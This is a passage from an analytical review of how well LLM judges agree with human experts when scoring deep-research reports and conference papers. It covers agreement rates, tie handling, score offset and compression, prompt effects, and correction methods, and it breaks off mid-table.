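In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) checked the judge of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer-science questions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, calculates four percentages for each report and averages them. Answer recall is the share of points on the question's checklist that the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of the report's paragraphs that address the question. Citation recall is the share of claims that the cited sources fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

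Five experts ranked reports from six systems in sets of three, with ties allowed. Two experts separately ranked each of the 200 sets. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, for at least 300 hours of work in total.

Each ranking of three reports gives three pairwise verdicts, for 600 in all. The judge agreed with a single expert on 51.6% of them, and two experts agreed with each other on 55.0%. The 3.4-point gap is too small to mean much, since each figure has a margin of error of at least 4 points.

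These percentages are near 50%, but guessing would match an expert only roughly 33% to 37% of the time, because a verdict can also be a tie. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.3 between experts and 0.25 between the judge and an expert. Both values indicate weak agreement, though clearly better than chance.

When two experts disagree, a judge can match only one of them, so the highest possible agreement rate is 55.0% plus half of the remaining 45.0%, or 77.5%. On the pairs where the experts agreed, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time. A third expert would also have disagreed with some of these shared verdicts, but Hwang and colleagues had no third ranking to compare.

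Other LLMs did about as well. When Hwang and colleagues reran the benchmark with several models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreement ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly exceeded the experts' 55.0%. The models' scores correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.92, so switching from one LLM judge to another mostly produces similar judgments.

### Ranking systems and ranking reports

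The judge did better at ranking the six systems than at ranking individual reports. Hwang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). Tau was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual reports. On the pairs where the experts agreed, it was 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for individual reports.

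Averaging explains most of the difference. Each system's reports appeared in about 100 sets, so chance disagreements over single reports largely cancel. If the judge and an expert each preferred system A's report to system B's on 60% of questions, independently of each other, they would agree on only 52% of the individual pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Yet after 100 questions, both would almost certainly rank A above B. A judge can therefore rank systems correctly even if it is nearly useless for deciding which of two reports to trust.

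Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias for or against one system. The judge ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, second of the six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting all the reports to one format made Elicit's harder to read. Without Elicit, tau for systems rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the experts agreed. But Hwang and colleagues left Elicit out after seeing that it caused the disagreement, which makes the higher figures less convincing.

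The six systems also form only 15 pairs. The judge and the experts order four of these pairs differently in their final rankings, and three of the four involve Elicit. A random ranking of six systems would match the experts' ranking at least this well about 14% of the time. The moderate correlation for systems is therefore weaker evidence than the low correlation for reports, which comes from hundreds of comparisons.

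### Experts who know the question well

In two smaller tests, Hwang and colleagues varied how well the experts knew the subject. For the first, four experts picked benchmark questions in or near their own field. For the second, all five wrote questions on topics they knew in depth, ideally from their own research. The judge matched the experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs in the first test and 57.3% of 75 pairs in the second, and tau fell from 0.50 to 0.25.

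Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but not how a specialist would. This is plausible because a general researcher, like the judge, has to rely largely on what the report contains, while a specialist also knows which studies the report should have cited and how strong the evidence is.

A follow-up by Hwang and colleagues supports this explanation. In 151 cases where the judge and an expert had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, they showed the expert the judge's verdict, with its reasoning where available. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often than deep experts, who were more likely to call the difference subjective.

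The main comparison is less secure. The 7.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points, and the two tests used different questions and partly different experts. The second test also replaced Elicit, which had been a major source of disagreement, with another system. This should if anything have raised agreement with the deep experts. When the experts rated reports separately on the judge's four measures, the judge agreed more with the deep experts on three of them. The difference was clear on answer relevance (54.7% against 43.3%) but less than two points on answer recall and citation precision. The judge agreed more with the near-experts only on citation recall (63.3% against 53.3%).

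### How ties and the choice of systems change the figures

Hwang and colleagues count it as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. They report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit can't produce that figure, because giving it for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%. Full credit would fit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners on 17.1% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether either report was better.

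The judge's scores rarely tie exactly, so Hwang and colleagues treated small differences as ties. They set the threshold so that the judge would produce ties about as often as the experts did. This is reasonable, but it means they fitted the judge's tie rate to the same expert verdicts they used to test it.

The choice of systems matters even more. Hwang and colleagues recalculated both kinds of agreement for different subsets of the six:

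| Systems compared | Two experts | Judge and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same judge can look far worse than a human or clearly better, even with the same experts and the same reports. A judge could achieve the result in the last row without any skill at reading reports. If each expert independently prefers the better system's report 83.7% of the time, two experts will agree on 0.837² + 0.163², or 73%, of pairs. A judge that always chose the better system, whatever its report contained, would agree with an expert on 83.7% of pairs. Both percentages are almost exactly those in the table. The first row is more relevant to someone choosing between two strong tools,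 although each two-system row covers only about 40 pairs of reports.

### The published figures side by side

Hwang and colleagues also collected the agreement figures from other benchmarks for research reports and long answers:

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Two experts | Judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
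| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |

The judge agrees with experts more than the experts agree with each other on only one of the five benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench, where the difference is 2.9 points. Removing a single system from ScholarQA-CS2 changed the gap between judge agreement and human agreement by more than 2.9 points. The comparison also depends on whether a benchmark checks its judge against individual experts or their pooled verdict.

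The rows are even harder to compare with each other. ResearchQA compared half as many systems as ScholarQA-CS2 and may have treated ties differently, so its experts weren't necessarily more careful, even though they reached 84% and ScholarQA-CS2's reached 55.0%. OpenScholar's 50% would be no better than chance if the judge had to pick a winner, but better than chance if ties counted as a third answer.

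### Ten pairs of AI-run studies

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent result in favour of an LLM judge. An AI system ran small experiments on ideas for machine-learning research and wrote up the results. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs. To check its judgements, the researchers recruited 50 people online, all with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI, and assigned five different people to each of ten pairs.

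GPT-5.5 matched individual experts on 68% of their verdicts, while two experts matched each other on 58%. Both figures use the same pairs and criteria, and both measure agreement with a single expert. GPT-5.5 also matched the experts' majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

However, the test is very small. The interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Coin tosses would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. The experts' 58% is also a low standard, since two people guessing would agree on 50% of pairs.

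When experts often disagree with each other, a judge can match their verdicts more often than an individual expert does. The published percentages and the five votes on each pair imply that a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched individual experts on either 72% or 76% of verdicts. GPT-5.5 came fairly close, at 68%. It may well have predicted the other participants' choices better than a typical participant, but ten pairs are too few to establish that.

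Artiles and colleagues call the judge "calibrated", meaning that they had checked it against people. A test of pairwise choices can't show whether a judge's scores match the experts'. The team also used GPT-5.5 to decide which of two short idea descriptions was more original, which is a different task from comparing finished reports.

### Validation designs that raise agreement

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a deep-research system in *A Tale of Two Graphs* and scored it on DeepResearch Bench with an LLM judge. Five annotators then read ten reports along with the judge's scores and reasons on 254 criteria, whereas people in the studies above judged the reports without seeing the LLM's verdict. The annotators marked 97.5% of the judge's verdicts "reasonable" and the rest "unreasonable".

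This figure measures whether people accept a verdict, which is much easier to achieve than independent agreement. If a report deserves a 7, a reader may also find a well-argued 6 or 8 reasonable. Reading the judge's argument first can also change the reader's opinion. In the follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, the experts had already disagreed with the judge in every case, but after seeing its answer, they insisted on their own only 15% to 17% of the time. An approval test could have counted most of those disagreements as agreement.

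Shi and colleagues cite the annotators' agreement with one another as further support. It was 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure. But people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. Five annotators who each rejected 2.5% of the verdicts at random would also get an AC1 of about 0.95. All five would approve the verdict on 88.1% of the criteria, close to the 88.6% that the real annotators all approved. The real annotators' 32 objections fell on 29 different criteria, so they rarely objected to the same verdict. Including some deliberately wrong verdicts would have shown whether the annotators could spot them.

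Another way to get high agreement is to adjust the judge on the test data. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had three experts score 120 reports, then rewrote the judge's prompts by hand until its scores came close to the experts' averages. They measured the final agreement on the same 120 reports, so some of the improvement may come from quirks of those reports and experts and not carry over to new ones. Jiang and Ng avoided this problem by fitting their paper reviewer on one set of submissions and testing it on another.

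Even after tuning, the judge's quality scores differed from the experts' mean scores by 0.72 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. Fan and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but they don't report how far each expert's scores were from the other experts' scores, or how large the error would have been if every report had received the same score. If the experts' mean scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9, giving every report the overall average would also produce an error of about 0.72. All 120 reports came from one system, so the experts' mean scores may have varied less than this, and giving every report the overall average would then have been more accurate than using the judge.

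Fan and colleagues also had experts rank three reports on each of the 120 questions, and the judge's rankings matched the experts' 61.11% of the time. It is unclear what this percentage counts. Hwang and colleagues list it beside other benchmarks' pairwise agreement, but Fan and colleagues describe an exact match of rankings. No whole number out of 120 gives 61.11%. The figure does equal 220 out of 360, which could come from three pairs of reports for each question or a separate ranking from each of the three experts. Guessing would match half of the pairs but only one in six complete rankings, so the result is modest if it counts pairs and quite good if it counts complete rankings.

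### One overall verdict or many small ones

A long report can be well organised but only half relevant and badly cited, and readers weigh these qualities differently when judging which report they prefer overall. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert mostly preferred the reports they had rated as relevant and complete, while another gave more weight to whether sources supported the claims. Asking narrower questions reduces this variation.

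In their two smaller tests, the experts rated each report on the judge's four measures before ranking the reports overall. The table combines the 135 pairs from both tests. For each measure, it shows how often the report the judge scored higher was also the one the expert preferred overall, and how often it was the one the expert rated higher on that measure.

| Judge's measure | Expert's overall preference | Expert's rating on the same measure |
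|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25% | 59% |
| Answer relevance | 27% | 50% |
| Citation recall | 47% | 58% |
| Citation precision | 51% | 50% |
| Average of the four | 61% | 62% |

The judge's answer-recall scores agreed with the experts' ratings of how completely a report covered the answer far more often than with their overall preferences. The checklist for answer recall would look worthless if it were compared with overall preference alone, so validating a rubric item requires asking people about that item. Splitting the judgement into parts shows where the judge and the experts differ, but it hardly changes their overall agreement (bottom row).

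A rubric can also fail because its items are badly chosen. ScholarQA-CS2 has an LLM collect the important points from several systems' reports and merge them into a checklist. In a separate comparison on 25 questions, experts preferred these checklists in 70% of match-ups. Checklists that an LLM wrote from memory won 40%, and those written by people won 28%. This suggests that human-written rubrics aren't automatically better, although experts' preference for a checklist doesn't prove that it is correct.

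Checking citations is an even narrower task, because the judge and the person can check the same claim against the same source. In the main tests, the experts chose which claims to check, and these often differed from the judge's. Hwang and colleagues therefore asked 15 researchers to check 80 claims that the judge had assessed. The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation did.

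In 85% of the disagreements over claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher considered not fully supported. These cases made up about a quarter of all the claims tested. Such errors make a report's citations look more reliable than they are. There is no figure for how often two researchers agreed, so some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what "fully supported" means.

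*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems write the related-work section of a real paper. Eleven PhD students in computer science compared the organisation of AI-written and human-written sections, rated how important individual facts were, and marked which references a good section must include. The benchmark's LLM judge agreed with them more than 70% of the time on each task.

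How good 70% agreement is depends on the task. If 70% of references were essential, a judge that called every reference essential would also reach 70%. For organisation, the students could call two sections similar, but the judge was instructed to pick a winner, so their tasks differed slightly. A general preference for AI-written text could also affect this comparison, unlike comparisons in which AI systems wrote every report.

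Rating smaller units of text doesn't always help people agree either. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians assessed 300 answers to patients' questions, a third of them written by physicians and the rest by two LLMs. Three physicians rated each answer, as a whole and sentence by sentence. Their agreement on correctness, measured with a form of kappa, rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences. Their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A reader can often check a medical fact within one sentence, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the question and the rest of the answer.

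Agreement on correctness was high partly because there were few errors to disagree about. The sentence-level ratings averaged about 97% correct. Physicians who made their few objections at random would still reach a kappa of almost 0.9, because this version of the statistic assumes that raters choosing by chance would use every category equally often. The rating method also changed which answers scored best. The physicians' own answers, which were shorter, scored 0.78 for correctness when rated as a whole and 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence.

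Sentence-level instructions had mixed effects on GPT-4o, the LLM judge. With three-point ratings, they increased its agreement with the experts on correctness but reduced it on relevance. When Bologna and colleagues reduced the sentence ratings to one yes-or-no verdict per answer, agreement fell on every criterion. They report that GPT-4o agreed with the experts on correctness and relevance about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and sometimes better. But they compared GPT-4o with the experts' average rating and the experts with one another, which favored GPT-4o because an average is easier to match than one expert's ratings.

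## Where absolute scores land on the scale

The agreement figures for papers, proposals and research reports mostly measure whether LLM judges and experts rank the work in the same order or reach the same verdicts, not whether their scores are close. The simplest error in the scores is a constant shift, like the 2 points in the five-paper example, but real judges usually have other problems too.

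### Offset, compression and group offsets

Write A for the judge's score of a text and H for its mean human score. Over a set of texts, these quantities describe where the judge's scores land:

mean offset = mean(A) − mean(H)

compression ratio = SD(A) / SD(H)

group offset = mean(A − H) within the group − mean offset

SD is the standard deviation, and a ratio below 1 means the judge's scores are compressed. A group could be a research field or all papers written with an LLM's help. A judge with a mean offset of zero can still score one field half a point too low and another half a point too high.

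Some compression is desirable. If human scores rise with the judge's along a straight line, the texts that the judge gives a score of a have an average human score of

mean(H) + r × [SD(H) / SD(A)] × (a − mean(A))

where r is the correlation between the two. Calibration requires this to equal a at every score. That happens only if the mean offset is zero and the compression ratio equals r. A calibrated judge that correlates at 0.4 with the human mean therefore uses only 40% of the human spread, because its evidence about any one paper is too weak to justify a 2 or a 9.

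In the study by Huang and Zhou, GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings of 232 papers had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, inferred from the published error, offset and correlation. The standard deviation of the human means was 2.16. The ratio of the two is about 0.4, close to the correlation of 0.405, which is the ratio a calibrated judge would have. The 2.13-point offset therefore accounted for nearly all of the miscalibration on those papers. On all ICLR 2025 submissions, the rank correlation was only 0.20, so a calibrated judge would have to use an even narrower range there.

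A judge's confidence can be calibrated even if its scores on the 1–10 scale are 2 points too high. Confidence is calibrated if the judge is right as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, if it gives each of 100 papers a 30% chance of acceptance, the conference should accept about 30 of them. Review forms use confidence scales such as 1 to 5, which don't correspond to probabilities, so nobody can check those ratings this way.

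Qin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence was about a third of a point higher than the reviewers' under all ten of their prompts, and almost uncorrelated with it (rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.05). With the plainest prompt, the model's confidence differed from a reviewer's by 0.61 points on average, less than the average of 0.78 between two reviewers. A judge that states nearly the same confidence for every paper would produce the same pattern, so the small difference is not good evidence of agreement.

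### How far the prompt sets the level

Qin and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 review 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions under each of the ten prompts. The plain prompt contains the paper, the review form and a scale on which 5 is a borderline rejection and 6 a borderline acceptance. A longer version adds reviewer guidelines, and the longest also adds rules on conduct and ethics.

The selective prompt tells the model to act as an area chair and give a 6 or higher only to papers with clear novelty, sound methods and strong evaluation. If the model is undecided between two adjacent scores, it is told to choose the lower one. The mark-down prompt gives 5.0 to 5.5 as the typical average at large conferences. It tells the model to form a rating and then usually lower it by about 1 point, or by up to 2 if the paper has noticeable weaknesses. The remaining five prompts vary the tone and depth of the review.

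| Prompt | Mean offset | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| With reviewer guidelines | +1.40 | 1.53 | 0.392 |
| With guidelines, conduct and ethics | +1.40 | 1.53 | 0.399 |
| Selective area chair | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Mark-down | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |
| Neutral tone | +1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Constructive tone | +1.30 | 1.45 | 0.389 |
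| Critical tone | +0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| Domain expert | +1.36 | 1.50 | 0.415 |
| Quick review | +1.36 | 1.49 | 0.407 |

With the plain prompt, DeepSeek's rating differed from a single reviewer's by 1.83 points on average, while two reviewers differed from each other by 1.40. The selective prompt cut the mean offset from 1.46 to 0.20 points. The rank correlation rose from 0.377 to 0.387, a change smaller than the margin of error of about 0.02 on each figure.

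The selective prompt lowered DeepSeek's scores almost uniformly. The gap between DeepSeek's score and the human mean had a standard deviation of 1.157 points with the plain prompt and 1.153 with the selective one, so the errors on individual papers were about as scattered as before. The average error fell only because the scores were lower overall. If the gaps follow a bell curve, subtracting 1.46 points from every plain-prompt score would have left an average error of about 0.92, slightly better than the selective prompt's 0.94.

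An error of 0.94 is also close to what giving every paper the average score would produce. Qin and colleagues trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict the mean human score. On papers left out of its training, its average error was 0.79 and it explained 37% of the variation, which implies an error of about 1.0 for that baseline. SciBERT's rank correlation was 0.607, well above DeepSeek's best result of 0.423.

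The mark-down prompt gave the closest mean, with an offset of 0.05, but the worst ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.321. The close mean is not evidence of better judgement, because the prompt supplied both the target and the size of the correction. The model also had to decide whether to subtract 0, 1 or 2 points for each paper, which may have added errors.

The prompt's tone affected the scores. The critical prompt produced an offset little more than half that of the neutral prompt, even though it included an instruction not to lower scores mechanically. The critical prompt also affected the sub-scores differently. On the four-point scales, DeepSeek scored soundness 0.08 points below the reviewers and contribution 0.51 points above them.

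The prompt largely determined how high DeepSeek's scores were but had much less effect on how it ranked the papers. The same paper scored 1.26 points lower on average with the selective prompt than with the plain one, so readers need to know the prompt to interpret a DeepSeek score of 6. Qin and colleagues ran only DeepSeek on all ten prompts, so other models may respond less strongly. The selective prompt also changed several instructions at once, so it is unclear which of them lowered the scores.

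### Differences between models

Score levels also vary between models given the same instructions. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models rate 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most of the models scored papers higher than the conference reviewers did. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored papers 2.43 points above the reviewers for NeurIPS 2022, 1.50 for ICLR 2023 and 1.81 for ICLR 2025. GPT-5.4 scored below the reviewers at both ICLR conferences, by 0.45 and 0.54 points, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored below them at all three conferences.

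The choice of papers may explain some of GPT-5.4's severity. For ICLR 2025, Li and colleagues balanced the sample across orals, spotlights, posters and rejections, so about three-quarters of the papers had been accepted. Human scores in such a sample are unusually high, so a judge that scores within a narrow range will look less generous there than on ordinary submissions.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found this pattern in their sample of 300 ICLR 2026 papers. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from the human reviewers' scores on rejected papers or posters, and were lower only on orals. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all three groups higher than the reviewers did, and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. Recent models therefore differ in how high they score, and not all of them inflate.

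Huang and Zhou gave three models the same direct-rating prompt with only the title and abstract of each paper. The offsets were 0.99 for gpt-oss-120b, 2.13 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.42 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's scores must have averaged about 8.6 out of 10, and its offset was nearly twice what Li and colleagues found for ICLR 2025. The two studies used different instructions, amounts of text and mixes of papers, so an offset from one does not apply to the other, even for the same model.

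### Why weak papers look over-scored even by a perfect judge

Researchers often group papers by their mean human score and report the judge's offset from it for each group. Inflation is nearly always greatest for the lowest-rated papers, but part of this pattern is an artefact of noise in the human mean.

A paper with a very low mean is probably weaker than average, but it has probably also drawn harsher reviewers than average. A new set of reviewers would tend to score it somewhat higher. If consensus values and deviations follow bell curves, the expected consensus value of a paper with human mean H is

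mean(H) + R(k) × (H − mean(H))

where R(k) is the reliability of the human mean. Huang and Zhou put it at 0.663 for ICLR 2025. A paper whose human mean is 2 points below average therefore has an expected consensus value only 1.33 points below average. A perfect judge, which gives every paper its consensus value, would score such papers about 0.7 points above their human means. It would also score papers whose human mean is 2 points above average about 0.7 points too low, so it would appear to compress the scale as well.

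Qin and colleagues, who warn about this problem, sorted their papers into three groups by human score. All four models they tested with the neutral prompt scored the lowest group 2.4 to 3.2 points too high. The group sizes suggest that these papers' human means were about 1.5 points below average, so noise would account for roughly half a point. DeepSeek's overall offset with this prompt was 1.33. Noise and the offset together explain about 1.8 points of its error on the lowest group, so at least half a point comes from DeepSeek's weakness at telling poor papers from average ones.

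Sorting by the judge's score avoids the artefact. If the judge has not read the reviews, the reviewers' deviations are unrelated to its score and average out within each group. This sorting also follows the definition of a calibrated score, which starts from the judge's score rather than the experts'. Another solution is to sort by one reviewer's score and compare the judge with the other reviewers, whose scores move back towards the average for the same reason.

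### Scores that hardly vary

The strongest score compression appears in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026). The main sample was 50 clear rejections, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear acceptances from ICLR 2026, grouped largely by human score. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed each paper three times, and Alharbi averaged the scores.

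| Group | Human mean | Each LLM's mean, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rejections | 3.4 | 7.0 to 7.2 |
| Borderline papers | 5.4 | 7.0 to 7.2 |
| Clear acceptances | 6.8 | 7.0 to 7.2 |

Noise in the human scores cannot explain why the LLMs' averages rose by at most 0.2 points from the lowest group to the highest. With a reliability of 0.663 for the human scores, a perfect judge's average would rise by 2.3 points. Even with the weaker agreement that Baumann and colleagues measured among ICLR 2026 reviewers, it would rise by about 1.6 points, assuming four reviewers per paper. For clear acceptances, the LLMs' scores were only 0.2 to 0.4 points above the reviewers' scores, so a study restricted to good papers would have missed most of the problem.

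Alharbi then had Qwen act as an editor, reading each paper with a pair of LLM reviews and deciding whether to accept it. Qwen matched the conference's decision 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepts any paper with an average LLM score of 6 or more. Average scores were 7 or higher in every group, so that rule accepts nearly every paper.

Both of Alharbi's models are well behind the best current models. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found a similar result with GPT-4o in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. They had it write complete reviews of 540 ICLR 2025 submissions without telling it to be lenient or harsh. They set aside one human review of each paper and sorted the papers by that review's score, as a measure of quality. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of the score that reviewer gave.

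A single review is a noisy way to sort papers. With a reliability of 0.327, even a perfect judge's average score would rise by only about a third of a point for each point on the set-aside review. The same limit applies to the remaining human reviewers, but their average scores rose clearly from the weakest papers to the strongest, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Sharma and colleagues also examined real reviews in which a detector found signs of LLM assistance. These reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other human reviews did, but the gap disappeared for better papers, so the reviewers who used LLMs evidently did not just copy scores like GPT-4o's.

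Scores can be compressed without being inflated. *Beyond Imitation* reports that AgentReview, one of the AI review systems it tested, generally gives scores between 4 and 6. A judge like this has a much smaller mean offset than one that gives 6s and 7s, but its scores don't separate papers any better.

*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025) found that Google's Gemini Pro also did poorly at distinguishing stronger articles from weaker ones when it graded 246 articles on information systems. But all the articles came from three top journals, so they probably differed less in quality than conference submissions do, and some bunching of the scores would be reasonable.

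### Offsets that depend on the kind of paper

When an LLM judge's scores span a narrower range than human scores, the gap between them depends on how highly people rate the papers in the sample. In a random sample of ICLR 2025 papers with no signs of LLM assistance, GPT-4o scored them 1.62 points higher than human reviewers did, but the gap was only 0.71 points for accepted papers.

A judge that gives every paper a 6 or a 7 can appear to favour a weaker group of papers, because its scores exceed the human scores by more for that group. In the random sample, Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored LLM-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, a gap 0.63 points larger than for the other papers. The human reviewers had rated the LLM-assisted papers about a point lower than the others. Among accepted papers, the difference in gaps disappeared, and the study concluded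 that GPT-4o did not favour LLM-assisted writing.

Qin and colleagues tested whether research fields still have different offsets after a correction for level and spread. They rescaled each model's scores with

A′ = aA + b, where a = SD(H) / SD(A) and b = mean(H) − a × mean(A)

so that the mean and standard deviation matched the human ones. They then compared average scores in seven fields for GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

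For papers on generative models and reinforcement learning, the remaining offsets were at most 0.11 points in either direction. All four LLMs scored learning theory papers 0.36 to 0.62 points too low. With 200 such papers, chance would normally account for only about 0.2 points. Theory papers contain far more formulas, and in the same data, papers with more formulas tended to get lower scores from LLMs relative to human scores. All four LLMs scored papers on societal questions, such as AI ethics, too high.

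These gaps do not show whether the models or the reviewers are at fault, since the acceptance data from Xu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be stricter in some fields than in others. If reviewers of theory papers give generous scores by the standards of the whole conference, a judge that applies one standard everywhere will look too harsh on theory. Stretching the judge's scores to match the spread of human scores cannot add information the judge lacks. If theory papers really are better than average and the judge only partly detects this, its scores for them will still be too low after stretching.

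The pattern may not be stable either. In Li, Xiong and colleagues' sample of ICLR 2025 papers, fields such as machine-learning systems and causal reasoning often had larger positive offsets, while the offsets for AI safety and fairness were smaller or varied by model. The sample had about 300 papers across all fields, too few to measure the offset precisely in most of them.

Field offsets of this size could change decisions, because many papers are close to the cutoff. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest mean scores. In this model, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's score by a single step on the scale would flip the decision on about 30% of submissions. With four reviewers, that step changes the mean by half a point, about the same as the models' offset for learning theory. If the LLM supplied only one of the four scores,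 the mean would shift by a quarter of the LLM's field offset.

### What might cause inflation and compression

One explanation is that LLM judges overlook faults. A judge that misses most of a paper's faults would deduct little for them, and weak papers would benefit most, so scores would be both inflated and compressed. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted a table. The two models found 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check claims. Including the papers' figures raised the scores and lowered the detection rate. This is only indirect evidence about scores, because contradictory numbers are not the usual reason for rejecting a paper.

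Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, compared written criticisms more directly, using 98 health research publications that experts had scored from 1 to 4 for a British university's internal assessment. When an LLM scored a paper too low, its review still covered more than three-quarters of the strengths the experts had mentioned, but when it scored a paper too high, its review covered less than a quarter of the weaknesses they had mentioned.

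Those results are consistent with missed criticisms inflating the scores of individual papers, but not with inflation in general. In Preiss and Yang's main analysis, 82 of 294 scores were too high and 68 were too low, so the errors nearly cancelled out on average even though the models missed criticisms. Preiss and Yang then told the models the correct score and had them review the papers again, which corrected 38 of the 82 excessive scores. Across their settings, reviews whose scores came down covered 24% of the experts' criticisms, and those whose scores stayed too high covered 20%. The models could therefore lower a score without finding many more of the faults behind it.

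Preiss and Yang suggest another cause, which is that LLMs trained to follow instructions often write in a positive style. This would make it easier for a model to raise a score than to justify lowering it. But the tendency cannot be universal, since GPT-5.4 scored below human reviewers. It can also vary with the model's role. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, but it was much stricter than the area chairs when Sharma and colleagues gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked for a final decision on each. It accepted 44, while the conference had accepted 107.

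That reversal suggests that the information in the prompt matters a great deal. In an extreme example from Huang and Zhou, all three human reviewers gave a paper a 1, but GPT-4o-mini, which had only the title and abstract, gave it a 7 and described the method as apparently sound. An abstract rarely reveals that an experiment is missing or a proof is wrong, so a judge that relies on the authors' own summary will tend to rate the paper as competent. But missing text cannot be the main cause everywhere, because Alharbi's models had the main text and scored just as generously.

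LLMs may also lack information about how reviewers use the scale. Review forms attach words to the numbers, and a model that treats "accept" as meaning "a solid paper" will give many more 7s and 8s than a conference that rejects most submissions. The selective prompt in the study by Qin and colleagues supports this explanation, because it spelled out what a 6 or a 7 required and had a large effect. General reviewer guidelines without those requirements lowered the offset by only 0.06 points. But the selective prompt also included an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt, so the information about the scale may not explain the whole effect. In Huang and Zhou's example, GPT-4o-mini gave the paper a 7 again even after being shown three similar papers with an average score of 3.7.

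A simpler possible cause of compression is that the judge has weak evidence about each paper. The calibration formula shows that such a judge should keep its scores close together. But those scores should also be close to the human average, which was 5.2 in Huang and Zhou's sample, whereas GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 7.3. Huang and Zhou also cite research in which LLM judges favoured particular numbers on a scale, which could make scores bunch at any level.

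## Ways of correcting the scores, and what each corrects

Researchers use five main methods to correct an LLM judge's scores, which correct different faults and need different human data. For example, subtracting 2 is enough if the judge scores every paper 2 points too high, but no arithmetic on the scores will fix a bad ranking.

| Remedy | Human data needed | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
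| Moving the accept line | The expected acceptance rate | Too many or too few acceptances | The scores and their order |
| Comparing texts in pairs | None | Some ties and bunching | The level of the scores |
| Averaging repeated runs | None | Random variation between runs | Offset, compression and consistent biases |
| Correcting an average | A random sample with human scores | The average of the whole set | Errors in single scores |
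| Mapping scores to human scores | A random sample with human scores | Offset and wrong spread | The order, and most of the error in single scores |

### Moving the accept line

Huang and Zhou compared GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings with Elo, which ranks papers from pairwise comparisons. The model saw only titles and abstracts. The two methods ordered 232 ICLR 2025 papers about equally well, and their rank correlations with the mean human score were 0.422 and 0.410. But with the acceptance threshold at 6, direct rating rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%.

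To find out whether this came from the ranking of the papers or the level of the scores, they gave each method its own acceptance cutoff, set to reject about the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. They ran this test on the 8,655 submissions that authors had not withdrawn, averaging three direct ratings for each paper.

| Method | Accept line | Share of papers below 6 it rejected | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
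|---|---|---|---|---|
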